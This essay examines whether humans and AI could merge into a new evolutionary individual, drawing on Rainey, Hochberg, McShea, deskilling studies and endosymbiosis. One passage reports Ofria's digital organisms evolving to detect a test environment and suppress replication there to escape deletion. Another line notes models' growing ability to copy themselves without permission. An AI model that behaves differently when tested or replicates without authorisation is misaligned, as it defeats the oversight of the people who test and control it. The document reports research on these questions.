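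Suppose half of all couples use assistant A and raise 2.2 children on average, while the other half use assistant B and raise 1.8. If every child inherits the family's assistant and later has children with someone who uses the same one, A's share of couples rises from 50% to 55% in one generation and to about 88% in ten. If children choose an assistant without regard to what their parents used, the difference in family size has no lasting effect on A's share.

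The example also shows how slow the process would be. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and companies replace their software far more often than that. Rainey accepts that hardware and operating systems will change rapidly. He thinks it is enough for children to inherit what the algorithms have learned from their parents. However, what one program has learned may be useless to the program that replaces it.

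At first, the AI would need people to persist, but people could manage without it. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people dependent too, until the law is no longer necessary. He also expects the partners to become more closely connected physically, because this would make them more likely to pass to the next generation together.

This is the least certain part of his argument. People could depend on AI in general without keeping the AI their parents used, just as they depend on food but can buy it from strangers. For a family and its AI to stay together across generations without a law requiring it, people would have to do better with an inherited copy than with a newly bought one. An assistant that knows a family's medical history might offer that advantage, but the advantage would have to last as new products improved.

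However, the law would require much less of people than the rules of a human beehive. Many parents would be glad to pass on a useful assistant, and Rainey notes that some already give their children old phones with the apps and information still on them.

He leaves open whether children should inherit an AI from one parent or both, but expects inheritance from one parent to be more effective, because mitochondria from two parents might compete inside the child and do harm. But if only mothers passed on their AI, the contents of a man's device would end with him and, as with mitochondria, selection would not remove contents that harmed only men.

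The same reasoning applies to partners other than AI. Rainey argues that if babies received all their microbes from their mothers and acquired none later, selection would act on humans and their microbes as units. He adds that medical practice could make this kind of inheritance more reliable.

Rainey is also concerned about who would control the copying. A government, party or religious group could require its followers to use AI that promotes its goals. In his essay, he adds that AI systems might demand a monopoly over their users. Such control could also weaken the pair as a unit of selection. If a central office rewrote every device, a child's AI would resemble the office's latest version, whatever the parents' AI had been like.

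### Would a hammer qualify?

One objection is that nothing in this scheme is specific to AI. People have long made hammers, and a good hammer can help its owner survive. Its design changes as people learn what works, and parents can hand it down to their children. If a person with an inherited AI is a new evolutionary individual, a person with an inherited hammer might be one too.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey accepts most of this. He finds the two cases strikingly similar and agrees that biologists could consider combinations of humans and other objects in the same way. But he notes that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, largely independently, in ways that make the user act, which a hammer can hardly do. He therefore expects dependence to develop much faster between people and AI.

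This reply explains why AI would be a more powerful partner, but not why it would be a different kind of partner. Learning is not one of Lewontin's conditions. If a law required every child to receive a replica of the parents' hammer, and better hammers led to larger families, selection would act on people and hammers together. The effect would probably be small, because hammers differ so little in what they do for their owners.

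AI does have another advantage over most possessions. A family with four children can leave its farm to only one of them or divide it into smaller farms, but it can give all four a complete copy of its AI. Even so, the objection shows that a merger can meet the conditions without being important. Its importance also depends on how much the inherited part varies, how strongly it affects reproduction and whether the two partners come to need each other.

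### One AI for the whole world

With the inherited devices described in 2023, every family would have its own AI. Two years later, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, considered a system that everyone shares. Their article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, appeared in *PNAS*, and Bownds (2025) reproduces its opening under the same title. Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI that is spread through institutions worldwide but works as a single system. It has no offspring, though it may modify its own code. It learns from people and gradually changes how they behave. Economic or other competition could help create such a system, so no one would need to design all of it.

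In this picture, humans provide reproduction and energy while AI coordinates information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea speculative but lists early signs that Rainey and Hochberg identify. AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI, which then affects their behaviour. As they rely on it for memory and decisions, they may find it harder to do without. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) adds that Rainey and Hochberg find it difficult to predict how such a transition would be adaptive.

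All three signs concern influence or dependence, and none involves a composite that has offspring. A worldwide system also faces the same objection as Heylighen's superorganism, that selection cannot act on a population of one. Bownds partly avoids this problem by suggesting that if different AI systems spread through different cultures, competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. There would be several units, but if they only expanded and displaced one another, they would be like Rainey's squirrels.

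A composite could also evolve as a unit without thinking as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, makes this point in response to Rainey and Hochberg. A navigation system may become indispensable to a driver but remain an outside aid. For Shi, a person and an AI would form a cognitive individual only if they jointly maintained a record of events over time. The person's memories would have to correct the AI's record, which would in turn have to change the person's later memories and reasoning. Both would have to use the shared record in many kinds of task, and the person would still have to be able to correct mistakes. Shi finds no evidence that any human and AI have reached this stage. A family that passed down its AI could meet Lewontin's conditions long before any of its members formed a cognitive individual with the AI.

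### Persistent, replicating and inherited AI

In his 2026 paper, Rainey considers what humans share with other lineages that produce something new from within. Usually the new thing remains part of the organism that made it. A duplicated gene, for example, can change how a cell works without becoming a separate individual. Transmissible cancers, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, are a rare exception. They began as an animal's own cells but escaped its control, spread to other animals and now evolve as independent lineages.

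A lineage that arises this way could instead become part of its host's life cycle. In microbial experiments that Rainey cites, mutant cells that exploited a simple group also helped to found new groups, somewhat as eggs and sperm give rise to new animals. These cases show that a new line of descent can begin inside an old one. They are weaker evidence about AI, because cells could divide long before they became cancers or founded groups, whereas a machine must acquire the ability to reproduce or depend on someone to copy it.

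Rainey then describes three routes by which humans and AI might become an evolutionary individual.

| Route | What happens to the AI | Does the composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | It stays in place and improves through updates, but has no offspring | No |
| Replicating AI | It forms lineages that reproduce, vary and evolve | Yes, if humans and these lineages become reliably coupled |
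| Inherited AI | Children receive AI derived from their parents' AI | Yes, if a stable rule governs the inheritance |

**Persistent AI.** Rainey puts today's large language models in this category, along with the worldwide system he imagined with Hochberg. Retraining preserves improvements from one version to the next, which he compares to Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Such an AI can act as a scaffold by changing which people do well, but the composite of person and AI does not reproduce. In a borderline case, institutions would allow people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People's reproduction would then depend on the system, but the system would still have no descendants.

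**Replicating AI.** This route would most closely resemble the merger of two microbes, because both partners would begin with their own lineages. Their interests could conflict, so Rainey expects people would need to punish harmful AI lineages or choose AI partners carefully, as legumes do with their root bacteria.

An experiment he describes in his essay suggests how difficult it might be to control AI lineages by testing them and deleting the harmful ones. The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with simple programs that copied themselves and mutated. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he moved each mutant to a separate test environment, measured its speed there and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Before long, mutants evolved that could recognise the test environment. They stopped copying themselves there, escaped deletion and spread once back in the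 main population. Ofria then varied the test environment at random, but new mutants evolved that got round this too.

Rainey regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for a transition that begins within a lineage. His example is the law on children's devices. The AI would have to pass reliably from parents to children, so that each child's AI descended from the parents' AI, but it would not have to enter the human genome. For Rainey, this inheritance distinguishes the AI from something like a dam, which may outlast the animal that built it but remains part of the environment.

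Language is harder to distinguish from inherited AI. Most children learn their parents' language, and it becomes essential to how they think. Rainey still counts it among the products that influence human evolution without creating new individuals. One reason might be that children also learn language from many people outside the family, so it does not follow family lines closely. If so, an inherited AI that went on to learn mostly from millions of other users would not form a new individual with the child either.

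Replicating AI and inherited AI could both lead to a human-AI composite that itself varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. Humans would draw replicating AI, initially an independent partner, into their life cycle, whereas they would build inherited AI and make it part of their inheritance.

In 2023, Rainey called mergers between humans and AI devices "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) presents the later paper more cautiously, as a way to recognise a transition rather than a prediction that one will happen. The institute has also announced a workshop on the topic for November 2026 in Plön.

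### Firms that have offspring

Companies could also become composites that reproduce. Rainey notes that they already vary and compete but do not ordinarily have offspring. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* attributes this to the large amount of resources needed to train people and transfer an organisation's structure. AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, might remove much of this need.

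Suppose a delivery company's AI agents store its routines, its methods of training staff and its rules for making decisions. Someone could copy the agents to another city, where they would help hire and train local workers. The new company would resemble the old one, and if it earned enough money, it could found others in the same way. Over time, companies whose routines were good at producing successful copies would become more common.

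Companies might evolve this way much faster than families with inherited AI, because they would not have to wait a human generation to reproduce. Each new company would still have to hire people and find customers, but that might take months instead of decades. Market competition would also act as a scaffold without any new law.

Schönfeldt, at the University of Vienna, describes the results as preliminary. They come from comparing theories, not from observing companies. The two accounts also don't support each other independently, since Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about how business structures could serve as scaffolds.

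If a head office controls all of a company's branches and updates their agents together, the branches are parts of one large company, not its offspring. Branches would count as offspring only if each kept the differences it inherited from the particular branch that founded it and passed them on to any branches it founded. Competing owners might preserve such differences, but a single owner would have good reason to copy the best routines to every branch.

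The human side of the composite poses a greater difficulty. A new company would copy its AI from its parent company but hire its people locally, much as a young squid collects bacteria from the sea. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep workers according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. This could change how people behave at work, but new workers would not inherit the change from previous ones.

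Schönfeldt argues that membership would also give humans and agents fitness advantages they would not have outside the company. For humans, a fitness advantage would have to mean more surviving children, and a company's success does not necessarily give its workers larger families. Even if it did, the workers' children could take jobs elsewhere. Companies could therefore become evolutionary individuals while people continued to reproduce outside them, in which case the human and AI lineages would not have merged as the two microbes in the first complex cell did.

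## Do humans and AI systems now meet the conditions?

For a person and an AI system to evolve as a unit, children would have to inherit the combination from their parents. At present they hardly ever do, because AI systems spread horizontally, from companies to unrelated people. A teenager who starts using a chatbot usually opens an account with one of a few companies and gets the same model as other new users, whatever the parents used. Sometimes a school or an employer chooses the system.

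### How much do children's assistants depend on their parents'?

Inheritance requires that children of people who use an assistant be more likely to use it than other children are. Parents and children may well use the same assistant, but that alone doesn't show inheritance, because two strangers may also use the same one if it is popular enough.

In the earlier example of assistants A and B, half of all couples had A and raised 55% of the children, so A's share rose to 55% when every child inherited the family's assistant. Now suppose that children choose for themselves and A is fashionable, so that 72% of children from A families and 65% of children from B families pick it. A's share rises to 68.85%, but it would have reached 68.5% even if both kinds of family had been the same size. Selection on families therefore adds 0.35 percentage points, and fashion accounts for the rest of the rise.

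The figures are invented, but the real link between generations could easily be this weak. What an assistant has learned about a user normally stays in that user's account. Parents could pass these records to their child, but the records would describe the parents, and the child would probably use them with a newer model.

### What shared models do to variation

If nearly everyone uses the same model, the AI can also cause little of the variation between composites. In the example, the choice of assistant makes a difference of 0.4 children per couple. When half of couples use each assistant, this choice contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04 to the variance in family size. When 99% use the same one, it contributes only 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.4², or about 0.0016. By Fisher's theorem, selection on the choice of assistant would then be about 25 times weaker.

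Human-AI composites vary partly because people use a shared model in different ways and some systems adapt to their users, but much of the variation comes from differences between people that existed before they had AI. When the company replaces the model, millions of composites change on the same day without any of them having reproduced. In this respect, replacing a shared model is more like changing the composites' environment than changing their genes.

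Models that people keep and retrain on their own devices would preserve more differences. Companies and volunteers already publish the weights of many models, so Rainey's scheme needs no technical breakthrough. It would need families to keep their own versions and pass them on, even though they could usually download a newer model.

### Do AI systems have descendants?

A company may run thousands of identical copies of a model at once, but these copies are a poor example of reproduction. The company starts and stops them according to demand, and a copy that works well doesn't produce more copies than the others. New versions look more like offspring, since engineers often reuse an older model's design, training data or weights. However, this mostly produces a series of products in which each replaces the last, which fits Rainey's category of persistent AI.

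Models with published weights come closer to real descent. A programmer can download a model, retrain it and publish the result, which others can then modify. The models form a family tree, and those that people find useful may leave more descendants. Lewontin's conditions do not require a thing to copy itself unaided. The RNA molecules in his example multiplied only because researchers supplied an enzyme, and crops evolve although farmers sow the seed. Some lineages of models may therefore already evolve by selection, mostly through people's deliberate choices.

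The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found them increasingly capable at tasks that would help a system copy itself without permission, but success in a controlled test is not evidence of an independent lineage. Even such a lineage would be only half of a human-machine composite. A model gains a descendant when a programmer modifies and retrains it, and nothing currently links that event to the birth of a human child.

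### Seven weeks and twenty-five years

AI models also turn over much faster than humans do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of how capable models are. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models that led this index held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change hands about 186 times in a human generation of about 25 years.

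Many people keep using a model long after a better one appears. But even if users changed models only every two years, they would go through about 12 in a human generation.

Two partners can merge even if one reproduces much faster than the other. Bacteria can divide many times within their host's lifetime, and *Buchnera* still became part of the aphid. New *Buchnera* descend from the bacteria already inside the aphid, so the partnership continues however often they divide. The crucial difference is that new AI models come from companies, which select them for their test results, cost and appeal to customers. These choices can change the AI dozens of times before differences in human family size have any effect.

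The mismatch would matter less if, as Rainey hopes, what the AI learned from a family lasted. But that knowledge would have to stay useful to dozens of successive models and still affect how many children people have.

### What happens when people lose their AI?

The members of a new individual must also depend on one another. Researchers have begun taking AI away from people to test whether they have come to depend on it.

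The most widely discussed study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen, then had it on for some days and off for others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 later ones done without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

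Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Any loss seems to have been in less serious growths, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

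The AI may not have caused the fall. The centres performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. But she also notes that in an earlier study using colonoscopy videos, people's eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking growths. Regular users might therefore lose the habit of searching the whole screen, which could explain how AI caused the fall.

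A newer trial from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
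|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this is mostly an effect of who did the examinations. The three of them who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappeared.

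The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors in Norway includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

An experiment in school mathematics gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers assigned AI help at random. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%,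 and the hint-giving version by 127%. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

The doctors might have lost a skill they had, whereas the pupils failed to gain one. Dependence is more likely to build up over generations when people fail to learn a skill, because a skill nobody learns will disappear when the last people who have it die. But the second version of the chatbot largely avoided the harm, so this outcome depends on how people design and use the tools.

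### Why a lost skill is not reproductive dependence

Even a large and permanent loss of skill would fall short of the dependence found in earlier transitions, such as that of mitochondria, which cannot reproduce outside their cells. Doctors who lose access to AI may miss some adenomas, but this would not reduce the number of children they could have. Their patients might suffer more than they do, but the median age of patients in the Polish study was 61, so missed growths would rarely affect how many children the patients had.

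The doctors' loss is also not directly inherited. Their children are not born worse at finding polyps and could be taught to do it unaided, whereas an aphid cannot learn to live without *Buchnera*.

The habit of using AI can also be easy to break. Zhou reports that her unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the unit stopped using the system.

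Dependence could become more serious if AI took over growing food, supplying water or treating infections, and people forgot how to do these things themselves. Losing AI would then reduce the number of surviving children. But people already depend on electricity in this way and have not formed a new individual with it, because they can get it from any supplier.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It discusses a proposal by the ecologist Yohay Carmel, who looks for transitions in human history using three signs: larger groups, more specialised members, and members who cannot manage without the group. He identifies six, from the first farming settlements to, more tentatively, today's global network. People have become harder to separate from their societies, but this does not mean that societies produce offspring.

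### Four reasons to doubt a human transition

Dependence is only one feature that biologists can compare with earlier transitions. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares human societies more broadly with complex cells, many-celled bodies and animal colonies. He argues that if societies have become individuals, they did so by a different route, but he does not claim to prove that they haven't become individuals.

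**People belong to too many groups.** Before selection can turn a group into an individual, the group has to be distinct, which McShea defines as having parts that are well connected to one another and less well connected to anything outside. A person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with different members, so none of these groups is clearly distinct. An army's ranks form a hierarchy of command rather than of parts within wholes, since a sergeant is not inside a captain as a mitochondrion is inside a cell.

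**Societies mostly grow or persist.** An aspen that spreads across a hillside by sending up new stems can displace its rivals without leaving offspring. McShea describes this mode of selection as "fitness is fatness". A thing can also succeed by lasting longer than its competitors. Neither mode produces complex adaptations well, because improvements have to build up one after another in a few slow-growing or long-lived things, whereas reproduction allows many variants to be tested at once. Societies do sometimes split or found colonies, but McShea thinks most have probably produced no daughter societies.

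**Human specialisation is reversible.** A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, and many ants have bodies suited to one job for life, but a firefighter can become a pianist. Humans also lack the separate class of breeders that many colonies have, and almost any small group that includes both sexes could found a new society. McShea cites Carl Simpson's model of why such a class matters. If a colony uses a large random sample of its members to found a new one, the sample is likely to include some defective members. A few dedicated breeders are less likely to pass on these defects, and once they exist, the other members can specialise further.

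**People have not become simpler.** Selection on a new individual tends to remove parts from its members, because the whole now does what those parts once did. McShea calls this a complexity drain. A free-living single-celled organism may need structures for swimming, catching food and getting rid of water, but a skin cell needs few of them because the body moves and feeds it. Plant and animal cells have fewer types of internal parts than free-living cells, and some worker insects have no ovaries. McShea finds no comparable loss in humans. Human brains probably shrank over the past few thousand years, but he does not consider this conclusive evidence of a drain, and people can still survive alone in the wild.

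McShea's complexity drain could also affect behaviour, so a skill that disappeared because AI performed it might eventually count as a lost part. The colonoscopy and mathematics results would not yet qualify, because they concern individuals over months or less. The drain is a change in a lineage, produced by selection acting on the larger whole.

McShea's four points do not count equally against a merger with AI. A person and an AI are different from the start, so the pair would not need to evolve specialised members, and mergers of unlike units do not need a separate class of breeders. One person with one inherited device would also be a fairly distinct unit, but a person who uses several assistants, each serving millions of other people, would fit McShea's description of a group with blurred boundaries. His point about reproduction applies fully, because a company whose chatbot gains a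 hundred million users has grown, but neither the company nor its users have left more offspring as a result.

McShea admits that his judgements are "impressionistic", so his comparison gives good reason for doubt but is not a measurement. Researchers could still map who interacts with whom, count how often societies divide and how many parts are lost, and measure how permanently people specialise. McShea also sets aside the possibility that a human transition has begun but is incomplete, although he thinks weak selection between societies makes such a transition unlikely to go far.

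### Do societies or cultures reproduce?

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* treats the lack of reproduction at group level as McShea's decisive point. It also cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that groups of foragers had few neighbours to compete with and replaced one another slowly, yet people adapted to new conditions fairly quickly. Supporters of group selection might reply that a group succeeds by attracting newcomers or raising more children. Sterelny regards this as growth, which does not in itself make a group fitter, just as a large tree is not fitter simply because it has more cells.

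It is also hard to say which groups were competing. People lived in small bands but moved between them so often that the bands differed little. Language groups differed more but did not act as units. Individuals learned from many people besides their parents, so a skill often had no single "parent". Learning from a chatbot trained on the writing of millions of people is an extreme case of this.

Other biologists think a transition has already happened, though in culture. Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, start from traditions, which are behaviours that people learn from one another. They consider the hunting and butchering of large animals in the early Stone Age, which required people to find suitable stone, make tools, obtain a carcass and cut it up. Each tradition was of little use without the others, so the whole set could succeed or fail together,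 somewhat like cells in a body.

Davison and Michod compare two stages of toolmaking. Oldowan tools, from about 2.6 million to 1.6 million years ago, were simple stones with sharpened edges. Acheulean tools, which appeared about 1.7 million years ago, included more refined handaxes worked on two sides. The new tools could have spread because people preferred them, because groups that used them did better, or both. Chimpanzees also have traditions, but most of these don't depend on one another, and chimpanzees copy less exactly than humans, who imitate closely enough to pass on a whole set of traditions intact. Davison and Michod conclude that people and their linked traditions may together form a "bio-cultural" individual.

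This proposal matters for AI because it pairs humans with something that is not alive. If toolmaking traditions could be half of an evolutionary individual, an AI system could in principle be half of one too. Davison and Michod note interest in whether computer-based groups are becoming new individuals, but think biologists should first establish whether an earlier transition produced humans and their culture.

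Their evidence for that earlier transition is suggestive at best. They acknowledge that the archaeological record cannot show what caused the change in tools, and they do not know where one set of traditions ends and another begins. They also doubt that traditions have a cultural equivalent of the division between breeders and workers, with some specialising in spreading the set and others in helping it last.

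*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* raises the more basic objection that a tradition is something people do, so it resembles a trait, such as a bird's song, more than an individual, such as the bird. On this view, linked traditions can evolve together, as the traits involved in flight did, without becoming part of a new organism. Davison and Michod could reply that genes once replicated separately and now form a genome, so the line between a trait and a unit is not always sharp. But people pass on traditions, such as language, to their peers as well as to their children, so people and culture can influence each other's evolution without forming one unit.

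### A unit of selection need not have a mind

Shi argues that even if a family and an AI evolved as a unit, they would not have to think as one. The merger that produced the first complex cell created a new evolutionary individual, but nobody supposes that it gave the cell thoughts.

Shi distinguishes five levels at which a person and an AI system can work together.

| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
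|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The AI does a task, and removing it leaves the person's usual ways of thinking unchanged | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI finds or organises information, while the person sets the goals and judges the result | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Lasting routines develop in which each partner's next step depends on the other's | Emerging |
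| Partial informational integration | Shared records make later behaviour depend on the partners' joint history | Possible in some AI agents |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Both partners maintain and revise a shared record of events and use it in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

The levels need not occur in order, and a person may rely heavily on an AI without reaching a higher one. The polyp detector is probably a scaffold, since it draws attention to part of an image and the doctor decides what to do. If doctors searched less carefully once it was turned off, that would suggest the tool had changed their habits, but not that doctor and machine had shared a memory.

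More direct tests would look for the two-way corrections that Shi requires and check whether their effects carry over to other tasks, such as planning or interpreting other people's feelings. These tests would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that people tend to accept whatever a machine tells them.

Passing all these tests would not make a partnership an evolutionary individual either. Someone might spend fifty years building a shared record with an AI, until neither could reason about the past without the other. If that person left the record to nobody, the partnership would end at their death without offspring.

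## What happened to the junior partners in earlier mergers?

Even if people and AI systems merged into one evolutionary individual, neither would be certain to remain part of it. In earlier mergers, one partner often came to control the other's reproduction. Some of the partners that lost this control have lasted about two billion years, while others disappeared or were replaced.

Being part of a whole can therefore mean several things. A part is integral if the whole cannot persist or reproduce without it. It is subordinate if the whole needs it but the part has lost control over its own reproduction or activity. It is dispensable if the whole can lose or replace it without reproducing less well.

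### Mitochondria lost most of their genes but kept their place

Human mitochondria still carry their own DNA, but it contains only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands. Thirteen of the 37 encode proteins, and the other 24 encode RNA molecules that help build those proteins. Human mitochondria use more than a thousand kinds of protein, so nearly all of these come from genes in the nucleus. The cell makes them outside the mitochondrion and imports them.

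Some of the missing genes disappeared because a bacterium living inside another cell no longer needed them. Others moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion broke down, fragments of its DNA sometimes entered the nucleus and became part of a chromosome. If the cell could use the new copy to make the protein and send it back into the mitochondrion, a mutation could destroy the original gene without harming the cell. Mitochondria also came to use many proteins whose genes did not come from the original bacterium.

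Biologists have several explanations for why a few genes stayed in the mitochondrion. One is that these genes encode proteins that sit in its inner membrane and strongly repel water. If the cell made these proteins elsewhere, it might have difficulty importing them or might send them to the wrong membrane. Another is that the proteins are part of the machinery that releases energy from food. A mitochondrion with its own genes can adjust this machinery when something goes wrong, while a nucleus that serves hundreds of mitochondria cannot easily respond to just one.

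A third explanation is that human mitochondria use a slightly different genetic code from the nucleus, so a gene that moved there now might produce a broken protein. This could explain why genes stopped moving to the nucleus in animals, but plant mitochondria use the standard code and have also kept some genes.

The explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not clearly favour one. The mitochondria of malaria parasites have only three protein-coding genes left, all for parts of the energy machinery. Several lineages that live with little oxygen have lost this machinery, and their mitochondria have lost all their DNA. This loss of DNA fits both the import and local-control explanations, since the proteins are no longer there to import or control.

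Mitochondria are integral to human cells but clearly subordinate. Genes in the nucleus encode the enzymes that copy mitochondrial DNA, and mitochondria normally reach the next generation only through the egg. Bourke regards inheritance from one parent as the way complex cells resolved the conflict between nuclear and mitochondrial genes.

Mitochondria can persist in reduced form without genes of their own. *Giardia*, a single-celled gut parasite, has tiny remnants of mitochondria that contain no DNA. According to *Adaptation of the late ISC pathway in the anaerobic mitochondrial organelles*, their only known job is to make iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of iron and sulphur atoms that many proteins need to work. This one essential job seems to have been enough to preserve the remnants.

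### A complex cell with no mitochondria at all

Biologists long thought that all complex cells needed mitochondria, because every one they examined had at least a remnant. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues described the first exception in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016). They sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the digestive tracts of animals.

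Nobody had seen a mitochondrion in *Monocercomonoides* under an electron microscope, but *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* points out that microscopists had often overlooked reduced mitochondria in other species. Karnkowska and colleagues therefore looked for the genes that even a reduced mitochondrion would need. They found none for importing proteins into a mitochondrion, for exchanging molecules with the rest of the cell, or for making iron–sulphur clusters the way mitochondria do. Their searches did find some of these genes in *Giardia* and other species with highly reduced mitochondria.

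Karnkowska and colleagues also checked whether their methods could miss a whole compartment. Microscopists had never seen a Golgi apparatus, which sorts and packages proteins, in *Monocercomonoides*, but the team found many genes for one. The search would therefore probably have found mitochondrial genes if there were any. The team could not rule out an organelle whose proteins had all changed, but no available method could have identified it as a mitochondrion.

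*Monocercomonoides* descends from organisms that had mitochondria, since its close relatives still have reduced ones. Karnkowska and colleagues reconstruct the loss as follows:

1. An ancestor adapted to life with little oxygen. Its mitochondria shrank and lost their DNA, and the cell came to produce its energy elsewhere.
2. A later ancestor acquired bacterial genes for another way of making iron–sulphur clusters, known as the SUF system.
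3. The mitochondrial method became redundant and disappeared.
4. In the lineage leading to *Monocercomonoides*, the rest of the organelle disappeared as well.

The main evidence for this order comes from *Paratrimastix*, a close relative that has both SUF genes and a mitochondrial remnant, as *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* notes. Researchers have since found parts of the SUF system in six more related species, according to *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes*. Where the system works in the cell is less certain. When Karnkowska and colleagues put SUF genes from *Monocercomonoides* into two other organisms, the proteins stayed outside the mitochondria or their equivalents. The team could not test this in *Monocercomonoides* itself.

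The cell no longer needed the mitochondrion once it had another source for everything essential that the mitochondrion supplied. By then the mitochondrion had no DNA of its own, so it could not acquire mutations that favoured its own survival.

But an alternative source did not make the loss inevitable. *Paratrimastix* has the SUF system but has kept its organelle, which contains enzymes for breaking down the amino acid glycine. The amoeba that causes dysentery also replaced the mitochondrial method with a bacterial one, but still has remnants of mitochondria. A partner whose most important function has been replaced may survive because it does something else useful, or perhaps just because no mutation has yet removed it.

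### How decay makes a partner hard to lose

Sap-feeding insects provide many more examples of partners that lost their independence. Plant sap contains few of the amino acids that animals need but cannot make, so the insects get them from bacteria that live inside special cells. According to Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, the bacterium *Buchnera* moved into an ancestor of aphids about 150 million years ago, and nearly all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species still have it. It has 400 to 600 genes left, according to *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer*, too few for it to live outside the aphid's cells.

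The aphid controls much of *Buchnera*'s life. Some aphid cells prepare to house the bacteria before any arrive, an aphid protein helps limit *Buchnera*'s amino acid production, and only mothers pass the bacteria on. But the aphid's control is incomplete. If one strain in an aphid divides faster than the others, more of it may reach her offspring, even if it feeds them less well. Selection among aphids limits the spread of such strains, because families that carry only the less useful strain have fewer young.

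The way aphids pass on *Buchnera* also makes its genome decay. Each mother gives her offspring a small sample of her bacteria, so the number of bacteria that contribute to later generations depends largely on the number of aphids and is much smaller than in free-living species. *Buchnera* also reproduces only by copying itself and has little chance to replace a damaged gene with a working one from another strain.

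In small populations, harmful mutations can spread by chance. A standard formula in population genetics gives the probability P that a single new mutation eventually spreads through an entire population of N clonal organisms:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the mutation's effect on fitness, so a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% has an s of −0.001. In a population of 1,000, its chance of taking over is about a third of a harmless mutation's. In a population of 10,000, its chance is more than 20 million times smaller than a harmless mutation's. Selection can therefore remove minor damage from a large population, but much of the same damage builds up in a small one.

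According to Bennett and Moran, the proteins of such bacteria work less efficiently and tolerate less heat than those of their free-living relatives. The bacteria make large amounts of other proteins that hold the damaged ones in shape, which uses energy. If the insect's food plant supplies a nutrient, the bacteria may also lose the ability to make it, and the insect can then live only on plants that supply it.

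Meanwhile, the insect adapts to its failing partner. In mealybugs, for example, the bacteria have lost most of the genes for building their outer envelope, and the insect's own genes now do this instead. This keeps the partnership going, but it also lets the bacteria lose more genes without immediate harm.

The insect also becomes dependent in ways unrelated to the original benefit. Because *Buchnera* is always present, aphid mutations that would be harmful without it can spread. As a result, aphids that lose *Buchnera* have few or no offspring even if their diet contains enough nutrients. Bennett and Moran compare this to addiction and note that hosts can become dependent even on a harmful microbe.

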